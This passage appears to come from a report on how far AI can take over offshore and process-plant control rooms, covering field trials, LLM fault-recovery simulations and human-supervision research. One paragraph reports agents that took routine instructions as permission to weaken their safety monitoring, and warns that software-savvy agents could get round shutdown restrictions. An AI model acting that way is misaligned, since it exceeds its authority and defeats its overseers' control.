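Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With one-minute steps and a γ of 0.99, a reward an hour away counts for about 55% as much as an immediate one. With a much lower γ, the software might learn to correct the level quickly in ways that waste steam an hour later. FKDPP needs about 30 learning trials on the simulator, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*.

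Engineers then test the policy against past records and live data, and check that it works with the plant's alarm and safety systems. At Yokkaichi, there was also a stage before direct control in which the AI suggested valve settings and operators typed them into the control system.

Once the AI had direct control, it sent its settings to the plant's ordinary control system. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* lists that system and a standard data interface among the equipment in the 35-day test. Staff at the plant told Yokogawa that the AI works within 5% of the target level. They were not worried because the plant has separate safety instrumentation and they could always stop the AI and return to normal control. For these two valves, however, normal control meant operators adjusting them by hand, so the fallback works only while somebody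 on shift still knows how to do that.

### What the Yokkaichi results show

Yokogawa reports that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control and coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year. The company observed no problems in almost a year of running, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. This is strong evidence that software can do a repetitive control task that operators had found demanding, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle faults, because a year on one column may not include a serious fault.

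During the 35 days, the operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They have since become comfortable with it, and staff say they have learned from watching it. But an operator who doesn't understand why a valve is moving will struggle to tell whether the movement is clever or dangerous.

Yokogawa's claim that the controller adapts to changes in the plant needs some caution. In 2023 the company announced that the same AI model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. It later reported that a new, more stable version of the model started up after that shutdown. Both could be true if the engineers also tried the old version. The difference matters because a company that has to retrain its controller after every modification also has to test it again.

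### From two valves to thirteen

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger application at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several FKDPP controllers jointly run the unit that removes acid gases. The unit washes natural gas with an amine solution that absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, then uses steam to drive these gases out so the solution can be reused. Each controller changes the conditions for the others, so their actions have to be coordinated.

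Aramco and Yokogawa introduced the controllers in three phases, covering more of the unit each time. As at Yokkaichi, they trained the software on a simulator and then connected it to the existing control system, keeping that system's safety functions. In the first results, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened manually far less often. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

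Fewer interventions could mean that the process needed less correction, or that operators had stopped looking for problems. Yokogawa also reports a more stable process, which supports the first explanation. Of the onshore cases, Fadhili is probably the most relevant to offshore work, since some gas platforms also have amine units.

One AI system does a bigger job at the Kawasaki refinery near Tokyo, where it controls the unit that heats crude oil and separates it into products by boiling point. ENEOS Corporation, which owns the refinery, developed the system with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. The AI has run continuously since January 2024, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). It reads up to 930 sensors, controls 24 key factors such as product properties, and adjusts 13 valves at the same time.

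ENEOS and Preferred Networks had earlier used an AI system to run a butadiene unit at Kawasaki, for two days in a 2021 trial and then continuously from January 2023. The system used 363 sensors and adjusted nine valves to control 13 factors, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023).

At Kawasaki, unlike at Yokkaichi, the AI also steadies the unit when the refinery switches to a different crude oil or changes the throughput. An offshore operator faces a similar task when a new well comes on and the mixture of oil, gas and water changes. Preferred Networks reports that the AI is more stable and efficient than manual operation, but does not quantify either improvement.

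The system was still in use in 2026, and ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both Kawasaki units as being in regular operation. But it had not spread as its developers hoped. In 2023 and 2024 they said they planned to install their AI at other ENEOS refineries and then sell it to other companies, yet in a February 2026 interview ENEOS (2026) still named only Kawasaki as an example of automated operation. The AI that the company hoped to have at nine refineries by the 2026 financial year was for maintenance.

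The spread may be slow because each unit needs its own simulator, tests and connections, though budgets or maintenance schedules could also be responsible. ENEOS aims to automate refinery operations with robots and AI by 2040, according to its *Digitalization at refineries*. That target is much more cautious than Devold's forecast for offshore platforms, even though ENEOS has an AI running a crude unit and Devold was describing an ambition.

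A similar controller could plausibly run an offshore separator in normal conditions. Slugs would disturb the separator more often than anything disturbed the column at Yokkaichi, but they are common enough for a platform's records to contain plenty of examples. The controller would also have less time to correct its mistakes, since an offshore separator can go from a high alarm to a trip in half a minute. Companies would still have to show that the controller worked on a separator, because results from an onshore distillation column don't prove that it would.

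### What companies have tried offshore

ABB started its Augmented Operator project in 2020 with OKEA, the oil company whose Draugen platform supplied the test data. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues built the project's tool around five questions an operator has to answer: whether anything is wrong, why, what to do about it, whether that will work, and whether the problem has happened before.

To detect a problem, neural networks learn the usual patterns in the process data and flag departures from them, ideally before an alarm sounds. To find the cause, the tool combines a map of how the equipment is connected with transfer entropy, a statistical measure of whether one signal's past helps predict another signal. For example, if a valve's movements help predict the level in a vessel, the valve is a plausible cause. Two signals can also pass this test because both respond to something else, so the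 map is important.

The tool finds possible remedies by searching records of what operators did in similar situations. This should work well for routine alarms and for starting and stopping equipment, especially for new operators. It will help less with a fault that nobody on the platform has seen, and it may pass on bad habits along with good ones.

The tool also lets operators try out an action before taking it. Tan and colleagues explain that ordinary simulators run only five to ten times faster than a plant of this kind, so if the process needs an hour to settle, the operator would wait 6–12 minutes for an answer. They therefore trained a faster neural network, which predicted ten minutes ahead how a change in the speed of a water-injection pump would affect signals that can trip the system. They consider the trial a success, but they give no error rate and did not compare operators with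 and without the tool.

Drilling companies have gone further and given software direct control. Offshore (2025) reported in April that Halliburton and Sekal had used automated "on-bottom" drilling on an Equinor well off Norway. Drilling is "on-bottom" when the bit is cutting rock at the bottom of the hole. Halliburton's software steers the bit. Sekal's software controls equipment on the rig and uses live models of the rock, the drilling fluid and the pressure in the well to stay within safe limits. The driller starts the automated drilling by pressing one button.

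This is closed-loop control on a real offshore well, so it is a bigger step than ADNOC's monitoring centre, which leaves drillers in control of the rigs. But cutting rock is only one part of drilling. The Deepwater Horizon crew had already finished cutting rock when they misread the pressure test, so automating that step would not have helped them interpret the reading. Halliburton and Sekal's announcement also gives no figures for accuracy, speed or how often the driller had to intervene.

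Of these trials, Equinor's AI assistant for the control room came closest to doing the operator's own job offshore. Ludvigsen told Havtil that the company dropped it because its decisions in the simulator were not reliable enough, but did not say how often it was wrong, what kind of AI it used or when it was tested. A system built on the models of late 2026 might do better, but it would have to pass the same kind of test.

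This failure deserves attention even though few details of it have been published. Nearly all the reported successes come from companies that sold or bought the system, and companies have little reason to announce projects they drop. The published record therefore probably overstates AI's success in control rooms.

### Language models on simulated plants

A reinforcement-learning controller learns one job on one plant. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read an alarm list, a procedure and a description of the plant, and suggest what to do without any training on that plant, so it is a more plausible replacement for the operator's diagnosis. Language models can also do ordinary control. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports a test in which one performed about as well as a conventional controller. But conventional controllers are faster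 and much simpler, so there is little point in using language models for this.

Researchers have therefore concentrated on fault recovery. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*. The language model proposes an action, and a separate program checks it against rules or a simulation before it reaches the plant.

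*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) applied this design to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have shared since 1993. Alhazmi works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC. The model could change set values, switch on protective controls that engineers had already built, carry out approved procedures such as a 25% production cut, or shut the plant down, but it could not move a valve directly.

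The test had 39 runs. In some, the plant's basic controls were enough. In others, a disturbance would trip the plant, or the plant had to change to a product grade that the basic controls couldn't reach. The basic controls kept the plant within its limits in 24 of the 39 runs. The language models Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in all 39, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about seven cents a run.

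These results seem less remarkable when compared with the alternatives. A conventional control scheme designed by experts succeeded in all 39 runs, and a simple table of rules kept the plant within its limits just as well. The dangerous runs only required switching on protections that were off in the basic controls. Alhazmi accepts that a fault with no ready-made remedy would be a harder test.

The language model was much better than the rule table at finding the cause. It named the right fault in all 15 dangerous runs, while the rule table did so in 2. A correct diagnosis matters even when the plant is already stable, because somebody has to repair the fault. But the scoring was generous, because the model could give up to 12 diagnoses in a run and only one had to be right. In practice, a wrong first diagnosis could send a technician to the wrong valve.

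The models also interfered too much. Across the four versions Alhazmi tested, they acted in 42 of the 60 runs where the best choice was to do nothing. This tripped the plant in one run and did no serious harm in the other 41. In the dangerous runs, Claude Sonnet 5 cautiously kept one of the main feeds about 19% lower than the expert scheme did. On a platform, that kind of caution would greatly reduce production.

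The model's performance also depended on the information it received. At first, its summary of the plant showed the target and the measured value for the product grade but not the difference between them. In one scenario, the model never acted, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points from its target. Once Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points. Replacing the operator would not remove the need for good displays, since somebody would still have to decide what information the software receives.

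### How good the diagnoses are

A stricter test gave much lower scores. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, asked seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to identify faults in 150 runs of the same simulated plant, choosing one of six answers each time. The models were right 65% of the time on their own and 77% of the time with advice from a small statistical program trained on these faults. The program alone was right 83% of the time.

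The models did worse than the program advising them mainly because they did not follow its advice. In 295 cases, the model was wrong at first and the program was right, and the model did not correct its answer in 140 of them. Models less often abandoned a right answer when the program was wrong, doing so in 15 of 99 cases. Choosing the right answer whenever either the model or the program had it would have produced a score of 93%.

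A company with a good diagnostic program should therefore compare any language model with that program, not just with having no help. But the program can only name faults that its developers trained it on, so a language model might still be useful for unfamiliar faults, which Kim's test did not include.

Language models now provide information in real control rooms. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes an assistant at two gas-fired power plants that answers questions about control logic, such as what could have triggered an alarm. Its developers first used an AI model to reconstruct the logic from PDF drawings, then found that the control software could export it directly. They have not measured whether operators respond faster with the assistant.

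### Acting on the diagnosis

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested what happens when a model acts on an uncertain diagnosis. They simulated a reactor and a distillation column with 22 alarms, spare pumps and 11 independent safety functions, and created 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without help, the plant stopped in 18 of them. When GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B was in charge and its proposals were checked, the number of scenarios in which the plant stopped usually fell to between five and eight.

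Most of the easy successes involved a failed pump, where the model only had to start the spare. An operator or a simple automatic changeover could do the same. The harder cases included a leaking drum. GPT-5 nano, acting without a check, lowered the drum's target level, which drew out more liquid while the drum was leaking. The plant stopped 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes with no help. The leak began at minute 10, so the AI cut the time available for fixing it from 36 minutes to 13.

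Checking the AI's proposals sometimes prevented mistakes like this. When GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, the plant stopped in nine scenarios without a check and in five when a program first simulated the effect of each action. That simulation was a perfect copy of the plant, which no real company has. When the model reviewed its own proposals, the plant stopped in 11 scenarios.

A check also takes time, and Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the AI computed its response. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant trips 6.9 minutes later. In a later set of runs, GPT-5 nano took about 8 seconds per decision without a check and two minutes with the simulation check. Mistral 7B took 6.75 minutes on average with that check, almost all the time before the trip. Even 8 seconds would use up about a quarter of the 30 seconds available in the fully blocked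 separator, before the remedy had any effect.

The researchers ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once, so small differences between combinations may be due to chance. The results show that language models can rescue a simulated plant from many faults, but neither these researchers nor Alhazmi compared the AI with human operators, so there is no evidence here that it does the job better.

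### What stronger models would change

The models in *OperAItor* are small, and the best agents of late 2026 are far more capable. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. An agent like that would probably diagnose many process faults better than GPT-5 nano. But a computer can check the answers to METR's tasks, and a model can often rerun its code after a mistake. A control room needs a success rate well above half, and some mistakes there cannot be undone.

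An agent may also exceed its authority. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News. Alhazmi's agents and those of Vyas and Mercangöz sensibly had no command for bypassing a shutdown function. On a real platform, the shutdown system's separate wiring and controllers would have to enforce this restriction, because an agent that is good with software may also be good at getting round software restrictions.

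Companies that have automated start-up have mostly used pre-programmed sequences, like those planned for Yggdrasil, rather than AI that works out the steps. The results from Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Kawasaki concern units that were already running. Alhazmi's simulated plant was also running at the beginning of each test, and a shutdown counted as a failure, so the AI never had to restart the plant.

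The tests also left out most of the operator's dealings with other people. They did not simulate technicians with unfinished jobs or field operators phoning to report a strange noise. None of them tested whether an AI reading the work permits would spot a problem like the missing relief valve on Piper Alpha.

| Operator's task | Strongest evidence for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Steady control | Direct control of process units at Yokkaichi, Kawasaki and Fadhili, for years at the first two | Results from an offshore process; all three plants are onshore |
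| Feed changes | The Kawasaki crude unit, which handles changes of crude oil and throughput | Tests with slugs and changing wells |
| Start-up | Little for AI; pre-programmed sequences already do parts of the job | A trial in which AI deals with a fault during start-up |
| Diagnosis | Simulator scores from 65% for a single answer (Kim) to 15 out of 15 with repeated attempts (Alhazmi) | A comparison with experienced operators; Equinor's assistant failed its simulator test |
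| Rare emergencies | Recovery from many simulated faults, including some combinations (Vyas and Mercangöz) | Faults with no prepared remedy, realistic time limits, and fires or gas leaks |
| Coordination with people | Almost none; advisory tools can search documents and past events | Tests with work permits, shift handovers, field operators and emergency announcements |

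## Whether a person can supervise an automated plant and step in

Staff at Yokkaichi were not worried about their AI controller, partly because operators could always switch it off and run the valves by hand. Most plans for AI in a control room include a similar fallback, with a person who watches the software and takes over if it fails. To do this, the operator has to notice the failure, work out what is wrong and act before the plant trips or something breaks. An operator who manages each step nine times in ten gets through all three less often:

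P(recovery) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

To reach the 90% success rate that safety calculations usually assume, the operator would have to manage each step about 96.5% of the time.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument against relying on a person to supervise an automated plant and step in. In *Ironies of Automation*, she argued that designers automate a plant because they consider operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection of difficult ones, and automation makes people worse at them.

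Operators may struggle to step in because skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner, yet will have to take over when something is wrong and controlling the plant takes more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

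More reliable software makes this problem worse because operators get less practice at stepping in. If an AI controller needs an operator to take over once every two years and five people share the control-room post, each of them will face a real failure about once a decade. Bainbridge gives no figure for how quickly operators lose their skills, so a company can't use the argument to work out how much practice they need.

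An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone with half a minute to bring a separator back under control doesn't have time for that.

People also struggle to stay attentive when very little happens. Citing experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour in these conditions. In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour but still caught most, so Bainbridge's claim is a bit strong. Control-room operators also have alarms, permits and phone calls to keep them alert, but their job becomes more like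 Mackworth's test as automation leaves them fewer problems to handle.

Bainbridge concluded that alarms have to monitor the plant, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators write down readings every hour doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a separator's outlet valve gradually clogs, the controller keeps the liquid level normal by opening the valve further. The operator sees nothing unusual in the level until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate.

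Finally, Bainbridge argued that a person can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the company installed it because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can. Nobody could follow the AI at the Kawasaki refinery in real time as it adjusts 13 valves at once. An operator could still judge the results, since they can see a level approaching its trip point without knowing why the valves moved. But if a few readings are enough to reveal the danger, an automatic trip can usually respond more reliably than a person.

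Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and for failures that develop within seconds. The argument is therefore strongest for plants that are costly or dangerous to stop, and for faults slow enough that designers expect a person to deal with them.

### What happens when the automation fails

Later experiments tested whether people cope worse with a failure when they have had more help from automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. In the meta-analysis, a higher degree means that automation does more of a task or covers later steps, such as choosing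 an action as well as presenting information.

The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. While the automation worked, people with more of it tended to perform better (+0.51). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had received more help tended to do worse (−0.34). Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the system is doing and will do next, also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29).

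The pattern was much stronger in experiments where automation went from presenting information to choosing actions, with a correlation of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. That figure appears to come from only two experiments, so it is weak evidence for having operators choose actions themselves. The correlations also measure how consistently one condition outperformed another, not by how much. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

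Even if the lumberjack effect is real, more automation may still make a plant safer, because people have fewer failures to deal with. If the software fails f times a year and operators rescue a share s of those failures, the number they miss is

f × (1 − s).

Suppose modest automation fails five times a year and operators recover from 90% of the failures, which leaves an average of 0.5 unrecovered failures a year. If more advanced automation fails once a year but leaves operators able to recover from only half of its failures, the average is still 0.5. At that recovery rate, the advanced automation would have to fail less than a fifth as often as the modest automation to improve safety. A company that reports only its software's failure rate omits the share of failures operators recover from, which is also needed to judge safety.

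Experiments with professionals could show whether the effect occurs in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analysed an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews worked through procedures in a full-scale simulator. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved and they did not handle failures significantly worse. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that complex plants are fundamentally different from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to them.

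Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The automation, a computer system that helped crews follow procedures, never failed. The failure was a plant valve that did not close. The experiment measured situation awareness by asking which readings were important, not what they were at that moment. Each condition had only eight crews, and the crews felt more out of touch when they had more automation.

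The reply's main point is right. Working automation may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but that doesn't show what the crew would do if the automation gave them the wrong step. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect remains unproven in complex workplaces, so it would be a mistake to treat the 2014 correlations as measurements of how control-room operators behave.

Other evidence is also mixed. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe and colleagues) found that workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted running. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed on workload and attention in partly automated cars, where the driver is supposed to watch the road.

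### Whether people improve on AI's decisions

Keeping a person in charge can lead to worse decisions, because people sometimes reject an AI's good advice or accept its bad advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread between individual scores.

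People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination fell further short of the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (g = −0.54), but it beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46).

Two tasks from one group of experiments show the difference. The AI was equally accurate on both, but the people were not.

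| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel review task, people did much better with AI than without it, but the AI alone did better still. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the arrangement that advocates of human command want.

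This result may partly reflect when the studies were done. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022–23. But newer work has found a loss again. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, and results varied widely between experiments.

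These results suggest that if a control-room AI becomes better than its operators, giving operators the final say on every decision could make decisions worse on average. It could still improve safety, because some errors are more dangerous than others. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets ten wrong, one of them dangerously. An operator who corrects the dangerous one but wrongly overrides 15 good decisions lowers the accuracy from 99% to 97.6%, but would still be worth having if those 15 mistakes were harmless. On a platform they might not be, because a needless shutdown has its own risks. The experiments mostly asked people to judge one case after another, so they don't show how often someone watching a plant would catch a rare error.

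Dividing the work may be better than having a person review everything. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. Just three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance, and their gain was not statistically significant. Still, the findings support giving software the tasks it does clearly better and leaving operators in charge of others, so that they have real work to do.

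### A simulated control room with an AI adviser

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in a setting much closer to a control room. In it, 47 students with limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms dealt with the three faults on the simulated formaldehyde plant from the alarm-response experiment described earlier. About half had procedures on screen, and the rest had both the procedures and an AI adviser.

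The adviser combined two methods. A probability model built from expert knowledge predicted the fault, sometimes before an alarm, and chose the relevant step of the procedure. If that step needed an exact setting, such as how much nitrogen to let into a tank, a reinforcement-learning controller calculated it. The adviser displayed this setting only if it fell within the range the probability model gave as plausible, and otherwise displayed just the range. The participant then made the change by hand.

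Students with the adviser reacted sooner, recovered from the first critical alarm faster and had fewer alarms. They also followed the prescribed actions more accurately and felt their workload was lower. But the plant ended up in about the same condition with or without the adviser. The comparison averages scores over the three faults and includes no significance tests, so small differences may be due to chance.

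The paper is inconsistent on two important results. Overall performance was better without the adviser according to the detailed comparison, but better with it according to the discussion. Situation awareness was lower with the adviser according to both sections, but higher according to the abstract and conclusion. It is therefore unclear from the trial whether AI advice leaves operators less aware of the plant.

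Eye-tracking showed that during critical alarms, students with the adviser looked mainly at its suggestion and at the control they had to adjust, and less at the written procedure. This saves time if the advice is right, but may make it harder to notice when the advice is wrong. The researchers treated the adviser's settings as ideal and did not include deliberately bad advice, so the trial tested how useful good advice is but not how well people supervise AI.

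Later work from the same programme provides little independent confirmation. Its two groups had the same tools as the last two groups in the experiment by Amazu and colleagues, where the adviser did not significantly reduce errors. *Experiment data*, by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, describes a dataset with the same combinations of alarms, procedures and AI advice, so many of the participants are probably the same people.

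Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to predict from the plant's records and the participant's actions who would fail during the alarm flood. They report 95.8% accuracy, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many people failed. They suggest that when such a model predicts failure, the system could automate the recovery if the operator agrees. That would require a decision from an operator who is already predicted to fail. For fast-moving faults, it would be safer to agree in advance on when the software may act.

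### Practice and better information

Engineers have proposed several ways to help supervisors, but few have good evidence behind them. In *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations*, Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues (2025) reviewed nine papers on automation and remote operation in the petroleum industry and found little empirical evidence for specific design measures.

The most direct way to keep operators' skills from fading is practice, and Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. This may increase steam use only slightly. The AI at Yokkaichi used 40% less steam than manual control, so if operators took over for half an hour in every 12-hour shift, the average saving would still be about 38%. But they would mostly be practising on a plant that is running normally, whereas they would have to take over from an AI controller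 when the plant is disturbed.

Operators need a simulator for that. Bainbridge points out that a simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Companies could also have the simulated AI give bad advice without warning. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis trained people on automation failures, so the results may underestimate how well a trained operator would do.

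In the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The 2026 analysis links explanations to a larger improvement over people working alone, but it can't show that the explanations caused it. Both analyses cover many kinds of task. A warning that two level sensors disagree shows an operator where to look, but neither analysis tested whether warnings about uncertainty help an operator take over a plant in time.

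A warning is probably more useful if it comes with a clear action. An operator who sees "Confidence 62%" has to decide what that means, but one who is told that the software now rates a sensor as unreliable and will hand over control in five minutes can prepare. Even this approach fails when the software is wrong but calculates high confidence, because it then gives no warning.

### Reviewing the control room with CRIOP

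Companies can use CRIOP, the control-room review method, to look for weaknesses in the handover before anyone has to depend on it. CRIOP began as a research project on crisis handling offshore and first appeared in 1990. Johnsen and colleagues updated it in 2025 to cover AI, remote operation and meaningful human control.

A review starts with choosing the participants, collecting documents and deciding when in the project to hold it. Operators, designers and managers go through checklists on the control and safety systems, the organisation of work, the layout of the room, the working environment, procedures and training. The checklists cover how the work is supposed to be done. The group then analyses specific scenarios to find out how people would really do it, and agrees on changes and who will follow them up.

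For the separator with the blocked outlet, a group might go through the 30 seconds between the high alarm and the trip. They would ask when the operator first sees that the AI has lost control of the level, which screen shows the valve, and whether one person can do everything in time. If one person can't, they can change the equipment or take the operator out of that response.

Johnsen and colleagues list ten main checks for a quick review. One is to analyse the tasks people will do, including the problems they face after being out of the control loop. Another is to make sure operators can grasp the situation at a glance, especially where AI is involved. Companies have used CRIOP at Yggdrasil and at Neptun Deep, a remotely operated platform.

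CRIOP is a sensible method, but there is little evidence of how much it reduces accidents. Johnsen and colleagues report that collisions and injuries on offshore supply ships fell after crews, managers and authorities began working on safety together. This supports involving the people who do the work, but it wasn't a test of CRIOP. A review also helps only if the company fixes the problems it finds. A Norwegian industry standard has recommended CRIOP since 1997, and the regulator still found serious alarm problems in control rooms 25 years later.

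### Holding the plant while a person takes over

Safe Mode Management, the NORCE method mentioned earlier, deals with the shortage of time by putting an automated drilling system into a temporary safe state. This is meant to avoid both an abrupt shutdown and a sudden handover.

Havtil describes three "what if" scenarios from the 2026 NORCE article. In the first, an AI system helps control well pressure, and its supervisor loses track of the situation because they can't see enough of the basis for its decisions. In the second, a language model makes errors in a drilling plan, and people use the plan without understanding the model's limits. In the third, an autonomous drilling system acts on uncertain data, and the driller can't see enough of what it is doing to intervene in time.

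Havtil gives no times for the autonomous drilling scenario, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose gas starts entering the well at half a cubic metre a minute, and the crew can safely handle up to four cubic metres. The system treats the first signs as measurement noise and keeps drilling. If the inflow stays constant, the time left is

t = (4 − V) / q,

where V is the volume of gas already in the well, in cubic metres, and q is the inflow in cubic metres a minute.

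The driller has eight minutes from the start of the problem. If they notice it after four, they have four left to understand it and act. Johnsen and Park estimated that handling an unexpected situation takes two to ten minutes, so only a driller toward the fast end of that range would act in time.

| What the system does | Inflow afterwards | Time left for the driller |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps drilling until the driller notices at minute 4 | 0.5 m³ a minute | 4 minutes |
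| Stops drilling at minute 1 and raises the pressure in the well | 0.1 m³ a minute | 35 minutes |
| Stops drilling and the mud pumps at minute 1 | 1 m³ a minute | 3.5 minutes |

Raising the pressure gives the driller ample time if the well can withstand it. Stopping the pumps can let gas enter faster, because moving mud adds to the pressure at the bottom of the well. A hold designed for the wrong problem can therefore leave the driller with less time than before. Before relying on Safe Mode Management, a company would need to show which states are safe for which faults, and how long each lasts.

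The system also has to detect the problem. In this example, it gains 31 minutes only if it stops treating the readings as noise after one minute. If it keeps treating them as noise, it never enters the safe state, and the driller has to notice the problem alone. Rodica Mihai, one of the NORCE researchers, asks how a rig could automatically detect and flag disagreements between systems that use different data and models. A separate monitor that compared the volumes of mud entering and leaving the well could start the hold even if the drilling software detected nothing wrong.

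Havtil describes no tests of how well drillers take over from the temporary safe state. A useful simulator trial would include both faults that the software recognises and faults that it misses, and would measure how often crews regain control with and without the safe state.

On a process plant, the same idea might mean choking the wells and holding the separator level steady while an operator checks the instruments. If the outlet is fully blocked, the inflow has to stop almost completely, so a temporary hold differs little from a process shutdown. Saghafian and colleagues describe an automated system that warns the operator as the operation approaches a limit and lets them intervene while there is still a safe margin. Once that margin is gone, the system acts without waiting for them.

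## What happens when control moves ashore

When a platform is run from land, the operator who has to intervene is often more than 100 kilometres away. Norwegian oil companies moved control ashore in 2017 for Valemon, a gas platform that is empty most of the time, and in 2019 for Ivar Aasen, which had about 70 people on board. Aker BP now plans to run the three platforms and all the subsea wells of its Yggdrasil development from one room in Stavanger, eventually with only two operators on duty.

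### Valemon

Equinor opened Valemon's onshore control room in Bergen in November 2017. The platform was a fairly easy place to start because it separates gas, condensate and water in a single stage and is designed to shut down safely on its own. A maintenance crew works on the platform for two weeks in every six.

The change reduced the need for maintenance workers more than for control-room operators. With two weeks on and four off, a permanently staffed platform needs three crews. Valemon needs only one, which probably explains the two-shift saving that Gjertsen (2016) predicted in *Remote operation of Valemon*, a presentation of the company's plans. But the onshore control room still needed two operators day and night, and Equinor's *Norway’s first platform to be remotely-operated from land* (2017) says 14 people would share those posts. On the offshore rotation, 12 people could have filled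 them, not counting cover for holidays and sickness, so Equinor moved its operators away from danger but needed about as many as it would have on the platform.

Gjertsen wondered whether the operators in Bergen would have enough to do. They now also watch Hywind Tampen, a group of 11 offshore wind turbines that supplies power to five other platforms. According to Havtil's *Tilsyn med Valemon* (2026), the report on an audit in March of that year, the turbines have their own screens and alarms, which a different part of Equinor looks after. Nobody had counted the turbines' alarms together with the platform's, so Equinor did not know how many alarms its operators had to handle in total.

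The platform's own system was in poor order too. Some alarm texts were in Norwegian and others in English, which reviewers had pointed out in 2016. The screens still showed connections to Heimdal, a platform that no longer exists, and safety functions linked to it had stayed blocked since 2023. Those blocks may have been harmless, but an operator who sees the same blocks every day can easily overlook one that matters. Staff had bypassed a low-pressure trip on the water-injection system for several years because the normal pressure had fallen close to the trip limit and kept causing shutdowns. Equinor had not assessed whether the plant still needed the trip or something in its place.

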